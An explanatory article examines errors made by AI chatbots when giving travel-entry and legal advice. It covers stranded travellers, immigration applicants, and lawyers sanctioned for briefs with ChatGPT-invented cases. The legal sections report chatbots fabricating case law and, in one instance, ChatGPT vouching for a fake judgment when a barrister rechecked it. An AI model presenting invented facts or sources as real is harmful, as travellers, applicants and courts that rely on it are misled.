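# Can AI Chatbots Be Trusted for Legal and Travel Advice? Errors, Evidence and Safeguards

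## What people ask chatbots about law and travel, and how the rules work

General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are chatbots that answer questions on any subject. Their developers did not build them for law or travel, but people ask them whether a trip needs a visa, which immigration route fits a family, or how long they have to sue a builder. The reply comes in seconds and usually sounds certain. The user must then decide whether to act on it, such as by buying a ticket, filing a form or letting a deadline pass. That decision depends on how the rules work and how the assistant arrived at its answer.

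### Who asks

In September 2025 the polling firm Yonder surveyed 4,189 UK adults for Which?, a British consumer organisation. About half (51%) said they used AI to search the web, and 12% said they always or often relied on it for legal advice. Of those who searched with AI, 47% trusted the results to a great or reasonable extent, as did 65% of frequent users. A third of all respondents believed that AI draws on authoritative sources. After testing six assistants, Which? thought that belief too generous.

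The best figures for travel come from a May 2026 survey of 2,000 Australians aged 18 to 30 by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT). In DFAT's *Interview with Cameron Furlong, 2SER The Daily* (2026), a radio interview, assistant minister Matt Thistlethwaite said about 30% used AI to plan overseas travel, compared with 68% who used Google, 60% booking platforms, 50% airline websites and 44% social media. According to Smartraveller, the department's travel advice service, 28% used AI for information about visas and entry requirements, 27% for safety advice and 19% for advice on local laws and customs.

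Smartraveller does not say whether the 28% is a share of everyone surveyed or only of those who used AI. The second seems more likely, because the first would mean that nearly every young Australian who planned a trip with AI asked it about visas. As a share of AI users, the figure amounts to roughly one young traveller in twelve. In the same survey, 82% said they were likely to cross-check what AI told them, though people do not always do what they intend. Using AI to plan travel seems less common among the wider public. A survey by the insurer Europ Assistance, reported by Explore Travel, found that 12% of Australians, 16% of Europeans and 22% of Americans had used AI to help plan or book a holiday.

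Even so, the Australian government thought the risk was large enough to warn the public. In the interview, on 13 August 2026, Thistlethwaite mentioned an Australian who was stranded at a Chilean airport after ChatGPT told him he didn't need a visa. Thistlethwaite urged travellers to double-check anything AI tells them against Smartraveller.

### How entry rules work

Entry rules are the conditions a country sets for admitting a traveller, including visas, travel authorisations, passport validity and transit rules. People tend to ask about them by country ("Do I need a visa for Canada?"), but the answer also depends on the traveller's nationality and type of passport, any transit points, the purpose and length of the stay, the date, and sometimes whether the traveller arrives by air or land.

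A visa is permission to travel to a country for a particular purpose, and travellers normally apply for it in advance with supporting documents. A travel authorisation is a simpler online clearance for people who do not need a visa. According to the US State Department's *Visa Waiver Program*, citizens of participating countries may visit the US for tourism or business for up to 90 days without a visa, but they must get approval from the Electronic System for Travel Authorization (ESTA) before they travel. A 2015 law requires some of these citizens to get a visa instead. Canada has a similar clearance called an eTA, Britain has one called an ETA, and the European Union plans one called ETIAS.

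None of these clearances guarantees admission. The UK government's guide for airlines, *Charging procedures* (2026), describes the ETA as permission to travel to the UK but not to enter it. Visitors still have to obtain permission to enter when they arrive.

Canada's entry requirements can depend on how a traveler arrives. According to the Government of Canada's *Find out about electronic travel authorization (eTA)*, a visa-exempt foreigner needs an eTA to fly to a Canadian airport or change planes there, but not to arrive by car, bus, train or boat. Citizens of certain other countries may qualify for an eTA if they fly, but need a visitor visa if they drive across from the United States. Someone who asks about "visiting Canada" without saying how they will travel has therefore left out a fact that determines the answer. The rules also differ for dual citizens. Most need a valid Canadian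 passport to fly to Canada, but American-Canadians can use either passport.

Transit rules are harder still, because whether a passenger needs a visa can depend on whether they have to collect their luggage. According to *Charging procedures*, an Indian citizen with a valid US visa can fly from Mumbai to Buenos Aires through Heathrow without a UK visa if they stay airside (without passing through UK passport control), leave from the same airport that day and hold the documents Argentina requires. If the same passenger is on the same flights but has two separate tickets and must collect a suitcase and check it in again, they have to cross the UK border. A US visa is enough for that kind of transit only when the journey is to or from the United States, so this passenger needs a UK visa unless they hold another exempting document, such as a US green card.

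Length of stay can do the same, even when the stay was in another country. In the guide's example, an Indian citizen enters the United States on a visit visa and later flies home through the UK. After five months in America, this traveller can change planes without a UK visa, but after ten months they need one unless they hold a green card, even if they extended the American stay legally.

Travellers who believe their documents are in order can still have a visa that doesn't cover the purpose of their trip or a passport that expires too soon. *Denied at the Gate* (2025), from the airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), describes a passenger on the way to a business conference with a valid visa that covers only tourism, and a couple whose passports have five months left when their destination requires six.

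The correct answer can also depend on the date. Britain launched its ETA in October 2023 and extended it to EU nationals in April 2025. Enforcement began on 25 February 2026, as the government told UK Parliament (2026). GovDiff's *Document checks and charges for carriers* (2024), a running log of changes to official guidance, records that from 22 September 2026 airlines may face penalties for bringing in passengers who lack a required ETA. A German who asked in January 2025 what to bring for a weekend in London could correctly have been told "just your passport", but the same answer a year or so later would have left that visitor unable to board.

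### Why a mistake surfaces at check-in

Airlines apply entry rules before any border officer sees the passport. Most check passengers against Timatic, a database of passport, visa and health requirements that IATA runs. IATA's *The ultimate source for international travel document requirements* reports that Timatic is used for more than 700 million passengers a year. A network of over 2,000 government and airline officials supplies the rules, and IATA makes around 70 updates a day.

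Travellers rarely notice any of this. *IATA Timatic* (Hayden, 2016) explains that the system usually returns a positive response and check-in continues. Passengers have to see an agent only if there is a problem. Some governments add their own check. The UK Home Office requires airlines to confirm through an automated query of its records that each passenger has permission to travel, and staff on flights to Canada scan passports to check for an electronic travel authorization (eTA).

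IATA checks the information it finds on websites, including official ones, because in its experience they are often out of date or describe rules that border officers do not enforce. IATA sells Timatic, so it has a reason to stress the faults of free alternatives. Still, travellers have to satisfy the airline, which relies on its own system.

Airlines check travel documents strictly because they pay for mistakes. Under *Charging procedures*, an airline may owe £2,000 for every passenger it brings to the UK without the right documents, and the airline always decides whether to carry someone. If the border refuses a passenger, the airline may also have to fly that person back at its own cost. Bird & Bird's *Court of Appeal Finds Ryanair Liable for Carrying Non-EU Citizen* describes a case in which both happened. A man who was not an EU citizen flew from Germany to the UK when EU free movement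 law still applied there. Whether he needed a visa depended on his family ties to an EU citizen and the kind of residence card he held. He argued that the German authorities had told him he did not need one. The UK Border Force still refused him entry and ordered Ryanair to take him back, and the Court of Appeal found the airline liable for the £2,000 charge. A check-in agent is unlikely to accept a chatbot's answer when even a reported assurance from public officials did not settle the matter.

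Sahin (2026), in *The Cost of a Denied Boarding is More Than You Think*, estimates that even a refusal before departure costs the airline between $2,300 and $16,000 per passenger, excluding fines and the cost of flying anyone home. The estimate covers staff time, occasional delays to remove a bag from the plane, legal exposure, the empty seat and lost future business. It is IATA's own projection, and Sahin, who heads Timatic there, openly acknowledges that nobody measured the cost. The article also recommends a Timatic product to airlines. The range is best read as a rough indication of why airlines care.

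The passenger's main problem is timing. As Sahin points out, nobody can realistically get a missing visa three hours before departure, and about a week before the flight is the last realistic moment for most electronic visas. Travel authorisations are quicker but can still come too late. Canada approves most eTAs within minutes, though some take several days. Delta's *Electronic System for Travel Authorization (ESTA) and Visa Waiver Program (VWP)* warns that US approvals no longer come in real time, so anyone who applies within 72 hours of departure risks having none when the flight leaves. A wrong answer can therefore go unnoticed for months while the traveller books hotels based on it, and be discovered only when it is too late to correct.

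### Legal rules, legal information and legal advice

Legal rights depend on jurisdiction, just as travel rules depend on destination. For example, since April 2022 a spouse seeking a divorce in England and Wales has not had to prove fault or a period of separation. In Scotland, a spouse still has to establish one of a few grounds, such as a year's separation with the other's consent. Someone in Leeds who gets an answer based on older English material, or on any Scottish material, will read about requirements that do not apply there. Which? advises people to name the jurisdiction in their question, since a chatbot may not account for the UK having more than one set of rules.

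Personal facts also change the result within a single jurisdiction. A customer in England who wants to sue a builder for breach of contract generally has six years to start the claim, or twelve if the contract is a deed. Most people asking about the time limit would not think to mention how they signed the contract, and many would not know whether it was a deed.

Lawyers distinguish legal information from legal advice. Information states what the law is, for example "a contract claim in England must generally start within six years". Advice applies the law to one person's situation, such as "your claim over the loft conversion is still in time, so issue it before March". Many places allow only licensed people to give legal advice. US states generally do this, and treat advice from anyone else as the unauthorised practice of law. In England and Wales, anyone can give most kinds of legal advice,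 but only lawyers and registered advisers can give immigration advice.

Chatbot users can easily cross the line between general information and advice without noticing. A user may begin with a general question, add a few personal details, and by the third message be reading something that looks much like advice. Travel questions often call for advice from the start. "Do I need a visa?" asks how a rule applies to one person, and the answer can only be as good as the facts that person thought to supply.

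### How an assistant produces an answer

Each assistant runs on a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text. It writes its reply one short piece at a time, picking a likely continuation of the question and of what it has written so far. When it works from training alone, it does not look up the rule but relies on patterns from training that ended before the user asked. It tends to get a rule right when many texts state it in the same way. It is less reliable on a rule that changed last month or covers only a few nationalities, though it can write about these just as fluently.

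Many assistants can also search the web. The system sends a query to a search engine and adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input, and the model writes an answer from that text, usually with links. This lets the assistant use information newer than its training data and gives the user sources to check. Which? noted in autumn 2025 that the option was often off by default, and OpenAI, responding to its findings, recommended that people researching products select ChatGPT's search tool. Search can also return outdated or fraudulent pages. EEAS's *Information on the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS)* (2025), a page from the EU's diplomatic service, gave the last quarter of 2026 as the start of ETIAS and €7 as the fee. By August 2026, as Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos* reported, the fee was €20 and the European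 Commission had postponed the launch without naming a new date. An assistant that found only the older page would cite an official source for the wrong date and fee. It could also find a scam site. Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, reported that the EU border agency Frontex and a travel agents' association had detected more than 150 fraudulent websites aimed at travellers.

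Chatbot errors take several forms, including fabrications and omissions, which call for different kinds of care. A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is an invented fact, source or court case that the chatbot presents as real. An omission occurs when everything in an answer is true but the answer leaves out a requirement the user needed to know. For example, a chatbot may correctly tell a British tourist that they don't need a visa to fly to Toronto, but fail to mention that they need an eTA to board. Readers can often catch a fabrication by searching for the case or rule and failing to find it, but they can miss an omission even if they check every sentence, because each one is true.

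## Travellers who acted on a chatbot's answer about entry rules

Several travellers have publicly described relying on an AI answer about entry rules and then being unable to board a flight or cross a border. The accounts vary widely in quality. One gives the exact question, a screenshot of the answer and a list of costs, while another comes from a company that sells visa services. In the best-known case, the answer was true, but the airline still turned the travellers away.

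### "No visa needed" for Puerto Rico

In August 2025 Mery Caldass, a Spanish influencer, was planning a trip to Puerto Rico with her partner, Alejandro Cid. She asked ChatGPT whether they needed a visa and understood the answer to be no, according to *ChatGPT gives wrong visa info, couple's vacation falls apart…* from VisasNews, a site that covers travel formalities. The couple booked flights and accommodation and planned their activities. At check-in, a few hours before the flight, they learned that they could not board because neither had an ESTA, the US travel authorisation.

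The answer Caldass reported was correct, because Spanish citizens can make short visits to the US without a visa. But Puerto Rico is a US territory with the same immigration rules as the mainland, so the couple still needed an ESTA.

Caldass asked, in effect, "Do we need a visa for Puerto Rico?" "No" answers that question completely, but she needed to know every document that two Spanish citizens must have before an airline will let them board a flight there, including the ESTA. Many travellers would treat these as the same question, because in everyday speech "visa" can mean any permission that a foreign country demands. Someone who already knew the difference between a visa and a travel authorisation would have had much less need to ask. The destination made the misunderstanding more likely, since a traveller who thinks of Puerto Rico as a Caribbean island may not connect it with US border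 rules.

Commenters on the story disagreed about who was at fault. VisasNews reported that some mocked the couple for not checking official sources, while others pointed out that the answer was not technically wrong and that the couple may have asked the wrong question. That defence is accurate but sets a low standard. People who ask about visas before a trip want to know what they need to board the plane, and a travel agent who answered only "no" would have failed them. The travel blog Your Mileage May Vary (2025) described the problem better when it complained that Caldass had not received enough advice.

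None of the reports gives a figure for the couple's losses. They eventually reached Puerto Rico and attended a Bad Bunny concert there, according to Ata in *ChatGPT travel tip strands Spanish couple at airport, TikTok video goes viral*. The mistake made them miss a flight and caused them a good deal of distress, but they did not lose the whole holiday, despite what some headlines implied.

Nearly everything known about the exchange with ChatGPT comes from a TikTok video that Caldass posted from the airport. It had more than 6.1 million views by 16 August, when The Olive Press published *Don't trust ChatGPT* (2025). In the video she says in tears that she always does research, "but I asked ChatGPT, and it said no". She also jokes that the chatbot was taking revenge for her insults. The news reports explain the ESTA rule but do not reproduce her question or the full reply, so ChatGPT may have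 mentioned the ESTA further down and she may have stopped reading at "no". The airline's refusal to let her board is easier to believe, since the rule requires it.

### Mark Pollard and the visa for Chile

Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist and author, was on his way to a conference in Chile in March 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about the entry requirements, and it wrongly answered that he did not need a visa. Australians at that time had to apply for one before travelling, and Pollard missed the conference. He is almost certainly the unnamed traveller whom the Australian minister Matt Thistlethwaite mentioned in his radio interview about AI and travel.

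Accounts differ on where Pollard's journey ended. *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport*, an AI-generated summary in the AI incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), places him at a Chilean airport, as Thistlethwaite did in the DFAT interview. But according to Hughes (2026), in *Bad travel advice from AI*, a marketing article for the betting company Bodog, he was in Mexico City and could not board his flight to Chile. That article is inconsistent, since one of its headings says Chilean customs officers turned him back, and its link for the story leads to the OECD entry.

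Pollard was more likely stranded in Mexico City. Airlines check documents before departure, so a passenger without a required visa would rarely get as far as Santiago. Someone retelling the story could also easily turn "stranded at an airport on the way to Chile" into "stranded at a Chilean airport". The location remains an inference, though, because none of the three accounts quotes Pollard's own post. The accounts also omit the wording of his question and how much money he lost.

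The rule is much better documented, and its history shows how quickly a true answer can become false. Australian Frequent Flyer's *Chile Removes Visa Requirement for Australians* explains that until 2020 Australians paid a "reciprocity fee" at a counter in Santiago airport. Chile then began to require a visa in advance, even for passengers changing planes, unless they had less than eight hours between flights on a single ticket and stayed inside the airport. On 17 September 2025 Chile dropped the visa for stays of under 90 days, with no notice. According to KPMG's *Chile* (2025), it did so through a decree that imposed a visa or prior authorisation on citizens of 104 countries and exempted Australia. The Chilean government had issued the decree in November 2024, ten months before it took effect.

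"No visa needed" was therefore correct before 2020, apart from the fee. It was wrong when Pollard relied on it and correct again less than six months later. The older rule may explain ChatGPT's mistake, although nobody can be sure without the exchange. People also had trouble keeping up with the changes. In the August 2026 interview, the radio host said that travelling to Chile without a visa sounded "a little bit unbelievable", although Australians had been able to do so for almost eleven months.

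Smartraveller, the official source that Thistlethwaite recommended, was also out of date for a time. When Australian Frequent Flyer reported the change, Smartraveller still described the old visa requirement, while Timatic, the database that airlines use, already had the new rule. An Australian who asked a chatbot that week, was told no visa was needed and then checked Smartraveller would have rejected a correct answer. But that mistake would have meant an unnecessary visa application, which is usually a smaller loss than a missed flight.

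### A travel writer refused boarding to Honduras

The fullest account is *I Trusted AI for Visa Advice and Was Denied Boarding* by Daniel Ross, a British travel writer who was touring Latin America. Ross gives no date for the trip, but he stayed at a hotel that opened in February 2025, so it was no earlier than that. He was in Medellín, Colombia, and due to fly to Honduras that evening when he realised he had not checked whether he needed a visa. He had not needed one anywhere else in Central America and assumed Honduras would be the same.

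Ross typed "Do I need a visa to travel to Honduras?" into the Chrome browser on his phone. The reply, which he attributes to Google's Gemini, listed UK citizens among those who could visit as tourists for up to 90 days without a visa. Because he typed the question into a browser, he was probably reading the AI summary that Google shows above its search results rather than using a chatbot.

The answer was wrong. British citizens needed a visa, and they could get one only by visiting a Honduran embassy. About two hours before departure, an agent at the Copa Airlines desk asked to see Ross's visa. He assumed that the airline's system had made an error and showed the agent a screenshot of the AI answer. He then opened the UK government's travel page for Honduras, hoping to prove that he was right, and read that he needed a visa. He normally relied on that page for visa questions but had not checked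 it that morning.

His route went through Panama, which he could enter, so the airline agreed to end his ticket there for a $100 fee. He then paid $237 for a flight from Panama to El Salvador, his next stop. He also paid $247 for one hotel night and used 17,000 loyalty points for another. A hotel in Honduras refunded $326 for a booking that was officially nonrefundable.

Ross put the total loss at $457, but this seems too high. The three new payments come to $584, and the hotel's goodwill refund reduces that to $258. He then added $200 for an unused flight from Honduras to El Salvador, but he would have paid for that flight anyway, and he had already counted the $237 ticket that replaced it. Compared with the trip he had planned, he spent about $258 more, plus the points. He also noted that his credit card's travel insurance does not cover visa problems, since the traveller is responsible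 for having the right documents.

Ross's account is the strongest evidence of the four, mainly because he published a screenshot, so readers can see what the system produced and do not have to rely on an upset traveller's memory. Some commenters thought Caldass's question was to blame for the answer, but Ross's was not. Although he did not state his nationality, the answer named British citizens and gave the wrong rule for them. The site that published the article earns commission on credit cards, so it has a reason to want readers but little reason to invent a mistake by Google.

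Ross also admits that he had twice before arrived at a British airport to find that his ESTA had expired. He does not suggest that AI was involved either time.

### A land border between Vietnam and Cambodia

In May 2026 the visa company iVisa publicised the case of Rita Santos, who is trying to visit every country in the world (Salivio, 2026, *iVisa warns travellers over AI visa advice after border snag*). A chatbot had told Santos that she could get a visa on arrival at a remote crossing on the Vietnam–Cambodia border, but officials there would not issue one to someone of her nationality. She waited for hours in 40°C heat, nearly fainted, and paid an agency a $250 emergency fee for help.

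The article does not identify the chatbot, the crossing, Santos's nationality or which of the two countries she was trying to enter, so a reader cannot look up the rule and confirm that the chatbot was wrong. It also omits the wording of her question. If she left out her nationality, the chatbot may have given a rule that holds for many travellers but not for her.

iVisa's own explanation is that airports and land borders often have different rules, and that chatbots blur the distinction. This is plausible, because Canada, for one, treats some visitors differently depending on whether they fly or drive. In Santos's case, however, the officials reportedly refused because of her nationality, and nothing in the account shows that she would have received the visa at an airport.

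The company gains from the story because it sells visa services to people who might otherwise ask a chatbot for free. Both Santos and an iVisa director are quoted on the need for a source that travellers can trust. The incident may well have happened as described, but it is the weakest evidence of the four because the only published version comes from the company and contains almost nothing an outsider could check.

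An airline's document check stopped Caldass and Ross in a city, where there were staff to talk to and other flights to take. Travellers who arrive at a land border on their own may have had no such check, so they can discover the mistake somewhere with no help desk and no easy way back.

### An invented canyon in Peru

Chatbots make mistakes about places as well as rules. In September 2025, BBC Travel reported on two tourists in Peru who planned to hike to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which does not exist. According to *Bad travel advice from AI*, a local guide warned them just as they were setting off, after they had spent $160. The hike would have taken them to about 4,000 metres with no oxygen supply or phone signal.

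The OECD database also covers this story. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Generated Travel Advice Sends Tourists to Non-Existent and Dangerous Destinations in Peru* (2025) names the canyon as an example and adds that such misinformation left tourists stranded in remote areas. In the guide's account, the hikers never reached a remote area. The airport in Pollard's story may have changed in a similar way, and anyone who collects cases from such summaries should look for the original account.

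A fabricated place is at least easy to investigate. *Bad travel advice from AI* also describes how ChatGPT told travel writer Jordan Waller to visit Palácio do Mago, a Lisbon venue where magicians supposedly performed. When Waller asked for more details, the chatbot said the venue was not real.

### What reported cases can show

These cases show that the harm occurs. Ross's screenshot alone establishes that a widely used system gave a false answer to a simple visa question, and that an experienced traveller acted on it. The errors took different forms. Pollard and Ross received a false rule, and Caldass received a true but incomplete one. Santos, if her account is accurate, received a rule that did not apply to people of her nationality.

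These cases cannot show how often chatbots are wrong, because nobody knows the number of wrong answers or the total number of answers. Even the share of travellers who use AI is uncertain. Salivio cites a February 2025 survey by the research firm Kantar in which 40% of travellers across ten countries had used AI to plan travel, but the Europ Assistance survey of holiday planning and booking produced much lower figures. Neither survey counted how many visa questions people asked.

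Travellers who get a correct answer board the plane and have nothing to report, so successes reach the news only when they sound remarkable. *Colombian Claims She Get US Visa in Four Days Thanks to ChatGPT* (Mendoza, 2025) describes how Karen Agudelo Londoño used the chatbot to prepare for her interview at the US embassy. She also completed the application form herself and watched advice videos on TikTok and YouTube, so it is hard to tell how much ChatGPT contributed. Her case also reveals little about whether chatbots state entry rules correctly, since it concerns interview preparation.

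Many wrong answers go unreported too. Smartraveller refers to "many instances" of AI tools giving incorrect visa and border information, but gives no count and describes no individual case. The people in the known cases all had some way to publicise their stories. Caldass is an influencer, Pollard an author and Ross a travel writer, while Santos had a company to promote her story. A traveller with no audience who misses a flight will probably tell only friends, or keep quiet after seeing how strangers mocked Caldass. Other people catch the error by checking and soon forget it.

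Errors are especially unlikely to come to light when a chatbot wrongly tells people that they need a visa. They may pay for an unnecessary application or choose another destination, but news reports come from people who were stranded, so these errors go unreported. While Chile still required visas, one commenter on Australian Frequent Flyer avoided an Antarctic cruise that started or ended there because of the paperwork. Someone who got the old rule from a chatbot after September 2025 could have avoided such a cruise unnecessarily and might never have found out.

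Wide coverage can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Pollard's experience appears in a government interview, an international database and a syndicated marketing article, but these all describe one incident, and Thistlethwaite attributed his version to social media. Articles in several countries covered the Caldass video, but none added a second witness to what ChatGPT wrote.

The cases also do not show that chatbots make such mistakes more common, because travellers made them long before chatbots existed. In a forum thread titled *Urgent*, an Australian about to fly to South America wrote that they had forgotten to apply for a Chilean visa. The poster blamed other things going on in life and did not mention AI. Ross let his ESTA lapse twice, and Gemini did not cause either lapse. A chatbot that leaves out a requirement does harm, but while some of the people who ask it would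 otherwise have found the right rule on a government website, others would have checked nothing.

To measure an error rate, testers need to ask the assistants a fixed set of questions with known answers and mark every reply. Travellers' accounts can't provide that rate because no traveller would bother to post about a correct answer.

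## Immigration applicants and litigants who relied on chatbots

Some of the evidence on legal advice is much firmer than the evidence on travel advice, because court cases leave filings and sometimes a published decision in which a judge explains what went wrong. The only record of a missed flight is usually the traveller's own account.

In some of these cases, people asked a chatbot about their own visa, tenancy or claim and acted on the answer. In others, they hired a lawyer who used ChatGPT without checking its output. Those clients may never have seen the chatbot's text, but their lawyers have professional duties that a regulator can enforce. People who rely on a chatbot directly often have nobody to catch its mistakes.

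### People who asked a chatbot about their own case

Two immigration examples come from the University of Oxford's *ChatGPT / Copilot and other AI tools are not appropriate sources*, a notice from the team that handles staff visas. An AI tool wrongly identified one person's funder as an endorsed funder for the Global Talent visa. Researchers with a grant from an endorsed funder can qualify by a quicker route. AI advice led someone else to believe, wrongly, that their job was on the Shortage Occupation List, which gave applicants for a Skilled Worker visa easier terms, such as a lower minimum salary.

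Both questions have a yes-or-no answer on a public list, yet a whole application may depend on it. The lists also change. Britain replaced the Shortage Occupation List in April 2024. Oxford gives no date for its cases, so the tool may have been describing a list that no longer existed.

Oxford reports only that both cases ended in "disappointment". It does not say whether either person applied, paid a fee or was refused, and they may have learned the truth from the university's advisers before applying. The cases show that false answers reach prospective applicants, but not that anyone lost a visa.

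In 2024 the Australian news site Crikey tested custom versions of ChatGPT for Australian migration, which users might trust more than ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI let paying customers create such custom versions by writing instructions and uploading documents, then share them publicly. Crikey found more than ten for Australian migration, and some had held over 100 conversations. One had instructions to act as a professional Australian immigration lawyer.

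Crikey gave the chatbots the case of a Ukrainian woman in Australia on a tourist visa who feared going home because of the war, and they correctly identified a permanent protection visa as an option. It also asked whether Tasmania could nominate someone who lived abroad and did not work in health for a subclass 190 visa, a skilled visa that requires a state's nomination. Every chatbot said yes, although the state's website clearly ruled this out. Anyone who believed the answer could have applied for a visa they had no chance of getting, but Crikey did not report anyone doing so.

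The test is now mainly of historical interest. The model behind those chatbots had no information from after April 2023, and a couple of questions could not establish an error rate even when the test was run. Daniel Ghezelbash, a refugee law scholar at the University of New South Wales, told Crikey he worried that a specialised chatbot might give users more confidence than it deserved. That concern still applies, because users cannot tell from a label such as "immigration lawyer" whether anyone checked the answers. Ghezelbash was himself helping to build a chatbot, backed by a community legal centre, for people with complaints about government bodies.

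Chatbots can also give bad advice without inventing a rule. *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk* (Bouzekrai, 2026) describes a tenant who came to the University of Sussex's housing clinic with a dispute dating back to 2022. She had nine legal grounds, including late protection of her deposit, missing safety certificates, noise and the removal of furniture. Bouzekrai, a law student at the clinic, thought AI had obviously influenced her case. Some of the advice was incomplete, some slightly but importantly wrong, and some had led the tenant to expect more than the law was likely to give her. Only a claim for the deposit remained feasible.

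The tenant had real problems, and one of the nine claims on her list was worth pursuing, but she could not tell which. A landlord's solicitor would have known which to take seriously, and a tenant who pursued all nine might have spent time and money on the wrong ones. The clinic saw the list before that happened, so the case is a near miss. The account is one student's recollection of one client, and it does not include the chatbot's answers or the reasons the other eight claims failed.

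In *Hancox v Kenneth Sutherland and Others* (2026), a UK employment case listed in Employment Cases Update's *practice and procedure*, the claimant used ChatGPT to create a 300-page skeleton argument, which is supposed to be a short outline of the points a party will make at the hearing. He was appealing because a tribunal had struck out his claim, meaning it ended the claim without a full hearing. The strike-out came first, so the ChatGPT document did not cause it. The listing does not give the outcome of the appeal. An argument this long can make a good point hard to find, and the other side's lawyers may charge their client for reading all of it.

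A chatbot can also write a better argument than its user can defend. The Law Gazette reported on a claimant who used ChatGPT to write her statement and submissions, then added her own details. The judge found the written material wordy but apparently relevant, while her oral arguments, which she had to make without the chatbot, were vague and often missed the point. He accepted that her grievance might be genuine but had a strong feeling that she did not understand the claim she was pursuing. He ordered her to pay a deposit and £1,000 towards the other side's costs before the case went further.

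In the United States, an insurer has sued OpenAI for the unauthorised practice of law, alleging that ChatGPT convinced a litigant to dismiss her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement (Bloomberg Government, *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*).

### Clients whose lawyers relied on ChatGPT

Muhammad Mujeebur Rahman, a self-employed barrister, drafted the grounds of appeal for a UK immigration case in March 2025. He relied on a Court of Appeal judgment called *Y (China)*, which ChatGPT had invented. According to *Immigration tribunal warns on AI misuse*, from the British immigration law news service EIN, its citation number belonged to a real case, *YH (Iraq)*, which did not raise the issues for which he had cited *Y (China)*.

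The Upper Tribunal examined the invented case at a hearing in June. Rahman offered several other authorities, but none supported his point. The judges handed him a recent High Court ruling on lawyers' misuse of AI and asked him to reconsider over lunch. After the break he assured them, on the basis of "ChatGPT research", that *Y (China)* was genuine. When they directed him to supply the judgment, he handed in internet printouts instead. He later wrote that he had meant to cite *YH (Iraq)* and blamed illness for the mistake. In July he accepted that this case was not relevant either.

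The tribunal found that Rahman had misused AI and tried to mislead it, and referred him to the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers. It also accepted that he had not originally intended to submit false material, because he had not known that ChatGPT could generate fake cases. Much of the harm to his position came from what he did after the judges questioned the citation, when he went back to ChatGPT, the source of the fake case, and treated its answer as confirmation.

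A chatbot may admit that it made something up when a user challenges it. *I'm Sorry, I Just Hallucinated!*, by the US immigration non-profit CLINIC, describes a tester asking ChatGPT how asylum law treats people who previously lived in a country the United States does not recognise. ChatGPT supplied a federal appeal case, *Campbell v. Barr*, that seemed to answer the question exactly. The tester could not find it in Westlaw, a legal database, or through Google or the federal courts' own records. When confronted, ChatGPT apologised and confirmed that the case was fake, which the searches had already shown.

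The effect on Rahman's client is unclear. The ruling concerned the barrister's conduct, and EIN does not report how the client's appeal ended.

The outcome for the client is much clearer in *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, a US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit decision of 1 June 2026, published by FindLaw. Heriberto Perez-Castillo, a Mexican citizen who had lived in the United States for most of his life, asked the court to review his removal order. He wanted "cancellation of removal", which can allow someone to stay if their departure would cause exceptional hardship to a close relative, in this case his American wife.

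His lawyer, Abdullah Salah, filed a brief that another lawyer, Farah Chalisa, had written under contract. The judges found 24 false or untraceable quotations and at least seven mislabelled or nonexistent cases. The brief also contained invented facts about the family. It described Perez-Castillo's children as "deeply integrated into local schools", although all were over 25 and had left education. It suggested that his wife might have to move to Mexico, although she had testified that she would stay in the United States.

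Chalisa said she had used ChatGPT only to correct grammar and style, and that it had inserted the false material without instruction. The judges doubted that a grammar check could cause so many errors. Salah admitted that he had not reviewed the brief before filing it. He filed a corrected version late on the night before the hearing, again without reviewing it, and it still contained at least two of the false quotations. The court fined him $5,000 and referred the matter to the Illinois body that disciplines lawyers.

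Perez-Castillo lost, but the court said his lawyers' failings in the appeal had not harmed his case. An earlier lawyer had not challenged the immigration judge's hardship ruling before the Board of Immigration Appeals, which alone was enough to defeat the petition. The court also treated his conviction for attacking his mother and siblings as a crime of domestic violence, which barred him from cancellation of removal. The court's conclusion seems right, because an accurate brief would have faced the same two obstacles.

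*7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse* (Sawicki, 2026) covers a case in which the removal order already existed when the lawyers wrote the brief. The court declined to overturn that order. Its opinion does not support the conclusion that ChatGPT got the man deported, though someone who saw only the headline might think so.

In another case, *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers for asylum seekers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, as Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, reports. One of the lawyers had filed an opening brief with several invented citations and quotations. Despite the fabrications, the court had already granted the clients' petition for review in November 2025, which kept their claims alive but did not itself grant them asylum.

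The merits of the underlying claims seem to have mattered more in these two American cases than the invented citations did. That offers clients only limited reassurance, because judges will not always look past a bad brief to find a good argument. Salah's client had a weak case, but someone with a strong one could lose if their lawyer spent a brief's limited pages on nonexistent law and left out the real law.

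### Why immigration mistakes are hard to undo

An immigration applicant who relies on a wrong answer may not be able to start again on the same terms, whereas a traveller who misses a flight because of one can usually get the right document and book another. Ghezelbash told Crikey that mistakes could lead to substantial costs, a rejected application and exclusion from later visas the person would otherwise have qualified for.

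Someone who applies under the wrong visa route because of a chatbot's answer may lose the fee and then have to explain the refusal every time they apply again. Visa forms, including those of the US and UK, commonly ask about earlier refusals. A refusal does not necessarily prevent a later application from succeeding, but leaving it out would be worse than disclosing it, since the authorities can compare the form with their own records.

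Some mistakes can't be undone once a legal deadline has passed, so a chatbot that leaves out a deadline can do as much harm as one that states a false rule. In the United States, a person generally has 30 days to ask a federal appeals court to review a final removal order. A chatbot might correctly explain how to appeal but not mention the time limit, and the user might learn of it too late.

An appeal filed on time can still fail if it leaves out an argument. Perez-Castillo's earlier lawyer did not raise the hardship argument before the Board, and the Seventh Circuit would not let his new lawyer revive it. Nothing suggests that the earlier lawyer used AI, but the same rule could affect applicants who write their own appeals with a chatbot, because they may not know that an argument left out at one stage can be unavailable at the next.

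False statements carry the heaviest penalties. US immigration law can permanently exclude a person who wilfully misrepresents an important fact to obtain a visa, although some people can apply for a waiver. The UK's Immigration Rules can bar someone for ten years if they used deception in an application. An honest mistake is not deception, but the applicant may have to persuade an official that it was honest. Saying that a chatbot wrote the statement is a weak defence, because applicants normally sign a declaration that the information is true.

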